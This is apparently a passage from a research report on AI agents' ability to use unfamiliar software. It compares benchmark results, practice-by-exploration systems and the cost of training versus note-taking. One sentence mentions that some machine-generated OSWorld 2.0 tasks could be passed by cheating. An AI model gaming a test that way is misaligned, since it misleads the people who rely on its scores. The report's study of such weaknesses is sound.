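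The test checks an average of 27 things in each final result. Full completion requires passing every check, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checks would get a partial score of 96% but no credit for full completion. Epoch AI uses full completion in its chart of the results.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI later announced a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two partial scores are not exactly comparable, because the test changed in August and OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline. The table gives some of the results collected by Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for AI agents.

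| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The result also depends on who runs the test. Snorkel AI, which helped create the test, found that Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of the tasks, but a table of Anthropic's results reproduced by Vellum lists 39.6% for the same model. Anthropic says it modified the tasks and the grading when it tested Fable 5.1, which may explain the difference. If Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 is also about eight points too high, that model completes around a third of the tasks.

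We have no human success rate to compare with these numbers. Two people independently completed each task as a check, so the tasks are possible, but we don't know how often an ordinary office worker would get all 27 details right. Models may already be faster than people. OpenAI estimates from a simulation that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They rarely failed at basic clicking or coding, so unfamiliar software doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

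AI agents can now complete most short tasks in common desktop programs. Tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and Future Humanism (2026) gives a human success rate of 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%.

### Applications built for a test

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), introduced in November, is the test that comes closest to using software the models were not trained on. Of its 300 tasks, 180 use 18 applications that the researchers built, including a bank, a ride-hailing service and a program for analysing network traffic. These programs are new but of familiar kinds, and one, for example, is called OpenTwitter.

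GPT-6 Astra solved 201 of the 300 tasks. Even if that includes all 120 tasks that didn't involve the new applications, it solved at least 81 of the 180 that did, or 45%. The real share is very likely higher. A model can therefore do useful work in a program it wasn't trained on, at least when it was trained on similar ones.

The human participants had basic computer skills and hadn't seen the tasks before. They took an average of 68 steps per task, and their success rate averaged 77.3% across the groups in the table below. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model by the same measure, averaged 68.5%. The table shows the highest score any model reached in each group, which slightly favors the models because the best model varies by group.

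| Where the tasks run | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

People did about equally well on every platform, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 95.8% on Linux and 18.8% on iOS. This difference supports Patel's argument better than any of the overall averages do. Someone who can use one kind of computer can generally use another, but the models' skill transferred much less.

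The agents' mistakes in the new applications look like the ones in *OSWorld 2.0*. In the banking program, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel program, an agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another. In both cases, the agent could operate the program but had lost track of what it had already done.

### Software that developers can copy

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding or maths, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. He mentions that models see less high-quality training data with images, and that video fills up the context window. But he thinks people underrate another reason, which is that models need a great many attempts from the same starting point, as described earlier.

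A developer can easily make copies of a coding project, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. The developer has to build a replica of the site, which takes a lot of work.

People who build tests have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own versions of 31 web services, partly because live sites change their layouts and block bots. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes another test, REAL, which has 112 tasks on replicas of sites such as Amazon and DoorDash.

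The results from Shen and colleagues fit Patel's explanation well. Developers can make as many copies as they like of a Linux machine, an Android emulator or a website they host themselves, but the Windows tasks require users to activate their own copy, and the macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. The best models beat people on Linux, Android and the web, and trailed them on Windows, macOS and iOS, with the largest gaps on the two Apple systems. They trailed on Windows even though the web has far more help pages and tutorials about it than about desktop Linux, so reading about a system doesn't seem to be enough to learn to use it well.

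This is only a correlation across six platforms. OSWorld has run on Linux since 2024, so developers have also had a reason to concentrate on Linux. The software that carries out an agent's taps on an iPhone may also work less well than its Linux equivalent.

Patel also predicted that computer use would improve quickly once models could build accurate replicas themselves. The rate of full task completion on *OSWorld 2.0* rose quickly between June and September, from a fifth to roughly a third. But the companies haven't said how much of the improvement came from replicas, so the increase isn't strong evidence for his explanation.

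### Exploring a program before the task

A model could also do what the annotators did, and experiment with a program before starting work. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without changing any weights. One agent sets practice tasks in the new software, a second attempts them and keeps notes, and a third checks the results in the software itself, without seeing the second agent's reasoning or notes. The system starts with about eight varied practice projects, then works through harder ones until the first agent decides that more practice wouldn't help.

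The researchers ran two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 82 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*. Practice raised the number of fully completed tasks from 31 (37.8%) to 35 (42.7%) and the partial score from 72.0% to 79.0%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the models completed one more of the 67 tasks after practice.

These gains are modest, and the agent that set the practice tasks knew what the real task would be, so the practice was closer to preparing for that task than to learning the program. Without practice, the system already had a partial score of 72.0%, almost the same as Astra's. Kimi K3 had scored 58.3% in its developer's own test, so having one agent check another's work may have helped more than exploring did.

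Practising on varied projects helped more than practising on hard ones. Zhu and colleagues compared the two stages on four tasks, including audio editing and marking out a liver on a medical scan. The average partial score was 74.5% with both stages, 65.5% with only the varied projects, and 56.5% with only the hard ones. On two of the four tasks, practising only on the hard projects was worse than no practice.

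Exploring real software can also do damage. Players of ARC-AGI-3 can press any key to see what happens, but an agent shouldn't test the "submit" button in a payroll system that way. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space were left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. An agent that explores therefore needs a test copy of the software, or good judgement about which actions it can't undo.

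### Changing unfamiliar code

For agents, using software overlaps with programming. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces instead of clicking through applications. It did worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

By Patel's reasoning, code should be the easier half of the problem, because it is text, an agent can run it, and it is easy to copy. Private code still seems harder for models than public code. In 2025 the data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models fix bugs and add features in real projects. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the problems from public projects and 14.9% of those from start-ups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. The private problems may simply have been harder, since Scale AI didn't match them with the public ones, and both models are now well out of date.

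Changes to existing code cause a different problem. Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions, and a function can work differently from one version to the next. In 2024 Zeyu Leo Liu and colleagues invented changes to 54 functions in Python libraries and gave models the documentation for each change. The open models they tested generally couldn't use it to solve problems. In 2025 Diganta Misra, Nizar Islah and colleagues tested models on 328 problems that each required a particular version of a library, and leading commercial models solved about half.

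A model's training can lead it to use the wrong version of a library. Its training data usually includes code written for many versions, and it may use the one that appears most often there. This particular problem doesn't arise with an in-house library that appears in no model's training data.

These studies mostly tested how well a model writes code in a single attempt. Agents that can run their code do much better on unfamiliar material, as GPT-5.4 did with the rare programming languages described earlier. But GPT-5.4 relied largely on writing Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code, a workaround that may not be possible with a company's complicated billing system. In Continual Learning Bench, the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement in fixing later bugs from experience with the same two software projects.

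Much of what developers know about a project isn't in the code, which may help explain why AI tools slowed developers down in a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, mostly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. METR suggested that the tools didn't help partly because the developers knew the projects so well, and the models lacked the unwritten part of that knowledge.

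That result no longer describes current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the work where AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design.

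### When training in advance pays

Suppose it costs $50,000 to prepare a model for one application, and an unprepared model spends $5 exploring the application in each session. Preparing the model pays for itself after

*50,000 ÷ 5 = 10,000 sessions*

if the prepared model never has to explore.

Notes spread the cost of exploring over several sessions, until the software changes and they go stale. With notes, the average cost of a session is

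*(cost of exploring + cost of writing notes) ÷ (sessions before the notes go stale) + cost of reading them*

Suppose exploring costs $5 and writing the notes costs $3. If the notes last 40 sessions and cost 20 cents to read each time, the average cost per session is $8 ÷ 40 + $0.20, or 40 cents. Training now pays only after 125,000 sessions. Stale notes can also cause mistakes before anyone notices they are out of date. If 1% of sessions go wrong and each costs $50 to fix, the average rises to 90 cents and the break-even point falls to about 56,000 sessions.

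A popular spreadsheet program might have 100 million sessions a year. Even at 40 cents each, the notes would cost $40 million, so spending $50,000 on training would be far cheaper. An in-house tool that ten clerks each open once a working day has only 2,500 sessions a year. Training would take four years to pay for itself compared with exploring every time, and 50 years compared with notes. The tool would have changed long before then, and the company would have to pay for the training again.

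So AI companies would train their models on Excel even if those models could learn new software as easily as people do. The training Patel points to therefore doesn't show whether the companies expect models to learn on the job. Paying to train models on tools that hardly anyone uses would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest the models couldn't use those tools without it. Patel's point about company-specific skills still holds. Training in advance rarely makes sense for those skills, so a model will have to learn them from exploration, notes or instructions.

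The round numbers in this example are invented, but published figures suggest they are reasonable. Thirty graduate students spent about 2,800 hours creating and checking the 300 tasks in *OS-Omni*, or 9.3 hours per task. At the $150 an hour that bankers reportedly received, each task would cost about $1,400. The 18 new applications have ten tasks each on average, so the tasks for one application would cost about $14,000, which may not include the cost of writing the application. For $50,000 a company would get about 36 tasks, and training might need more.

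*OSWorld 2.0* reports average costs of $2.40 to $76 per task, depending on the model and settings. Simular, a company that helped create the test, reports $15.70 for its own agent. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent about 14% of their activity working out how their tools behave. If this exploration also took 14% of the money, it would cost about $2 per task for Simular's agent and $10 for Opus 4.8 at its best setting. Preparation costing $14,000 to $50,000 would then break even after between 1,400 and 25,000 sessions.

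These prices are changing fast. IBTimes UK, citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. If exploring became cheaper by the same factor, the break-even point would more than triple, unless preparation became cheaper too.

### Practice environments built by models

Patel expects models to become able to build the practice environments, which would make preparation much cheaper. Patel adds that rebuilding a complex application from scratch is excellent training in coding.

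Besides building a copy of an application, someone has to create realistic tasks for it and a reliable way to score them. *OSWorld 2.0* used a language model to suggest tasks, but the files the model proposed were unrealistic, many tasks just strung unrelated operations together, and some could be passed by cheating. The model was kept as a source of ideas, but about 90% of the final tasks came mainly from trained annotators. That was in the first half of 2026, and newer models may well do better.

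A company that owns its in-house software can run as many copies as it likes, and many companies already keep a test version for their developers. An agent could practise on that version, so nobody would have to imitate the program from the outside. The usual difficulty is that the program may depend on customer data and outside services that the company can't copy.

General progress could also reduce the preparation needed. Marosi and Antal's experiments with withheld skills suggest that a more capable model needs less training to add a missing skill. If this applies to software, each new generation of models would need fewer practice tasks per application. But Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models of late 2026, scored 44 points lower on iOS than on Linux, so general progress hasn't yet made up for whatever the model lacked on iOS.

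### Could automated research find a better way to learn?

Forethought accepts that today's methods need far too much data to learn every job this way. It expects AI companies to automate AI research first, and expects the automated researchers to find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. Companies could then use that algorithm to train AI to do the rest of the economy's work.

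Forethought argues that a learning method invented inside a datacentre could still work on messy real jobs, because learning algorithms generalise well even though the networks they train generalise poorly. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network it trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could also check this as they go by developing a method on maths and coding, then seeing whether it can learn specialised accounting programs and convoluted government IT systems. This is a sensible test because it would directly show whether the method can learn arbitrary software.

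Such a learner would still need data on how people do their work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. To learn what only one employee knows, the AI would have to shadow that employee.

Patel finds the whole plan very implausible. He doubts that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied researchers for most of a century. His argument isn't decisive, because a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it. A reader commenting on Forethought's article explains the difficulty better: good research at a moving frontier requires judgement about what to try next, which researchers have to form from few examples.

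Forethought partly agrees. Models learned today's techniques from millions of tutorials, discussions and code files, and nobody will have written any of these for a technique an AI invented last week. Forethought expects this to slow automated research without stopping it, and says a shortage of data might also significantly delay the automation of AI research. Its reply to Patel therefore depends on models overcoming the weakness he describes, in at least one field, before they have the algorithm that would fix it. That could happen, because AI research is unusually easy for AI companies to observe and practise, but that possibility isn't evidence of how well current models handle a program they haven't seen.

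Access to company data could also remain a problem after the learning algorithm is solved. Many companies regard their internal data as their main advantage over competitors, and Forethought notes that AI vendors now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. It expects companies to eventually agree to private versions of a model that work only for them. Each version would learn from only one company's data, so it would learn more slowly than a model trained on data from many companies.
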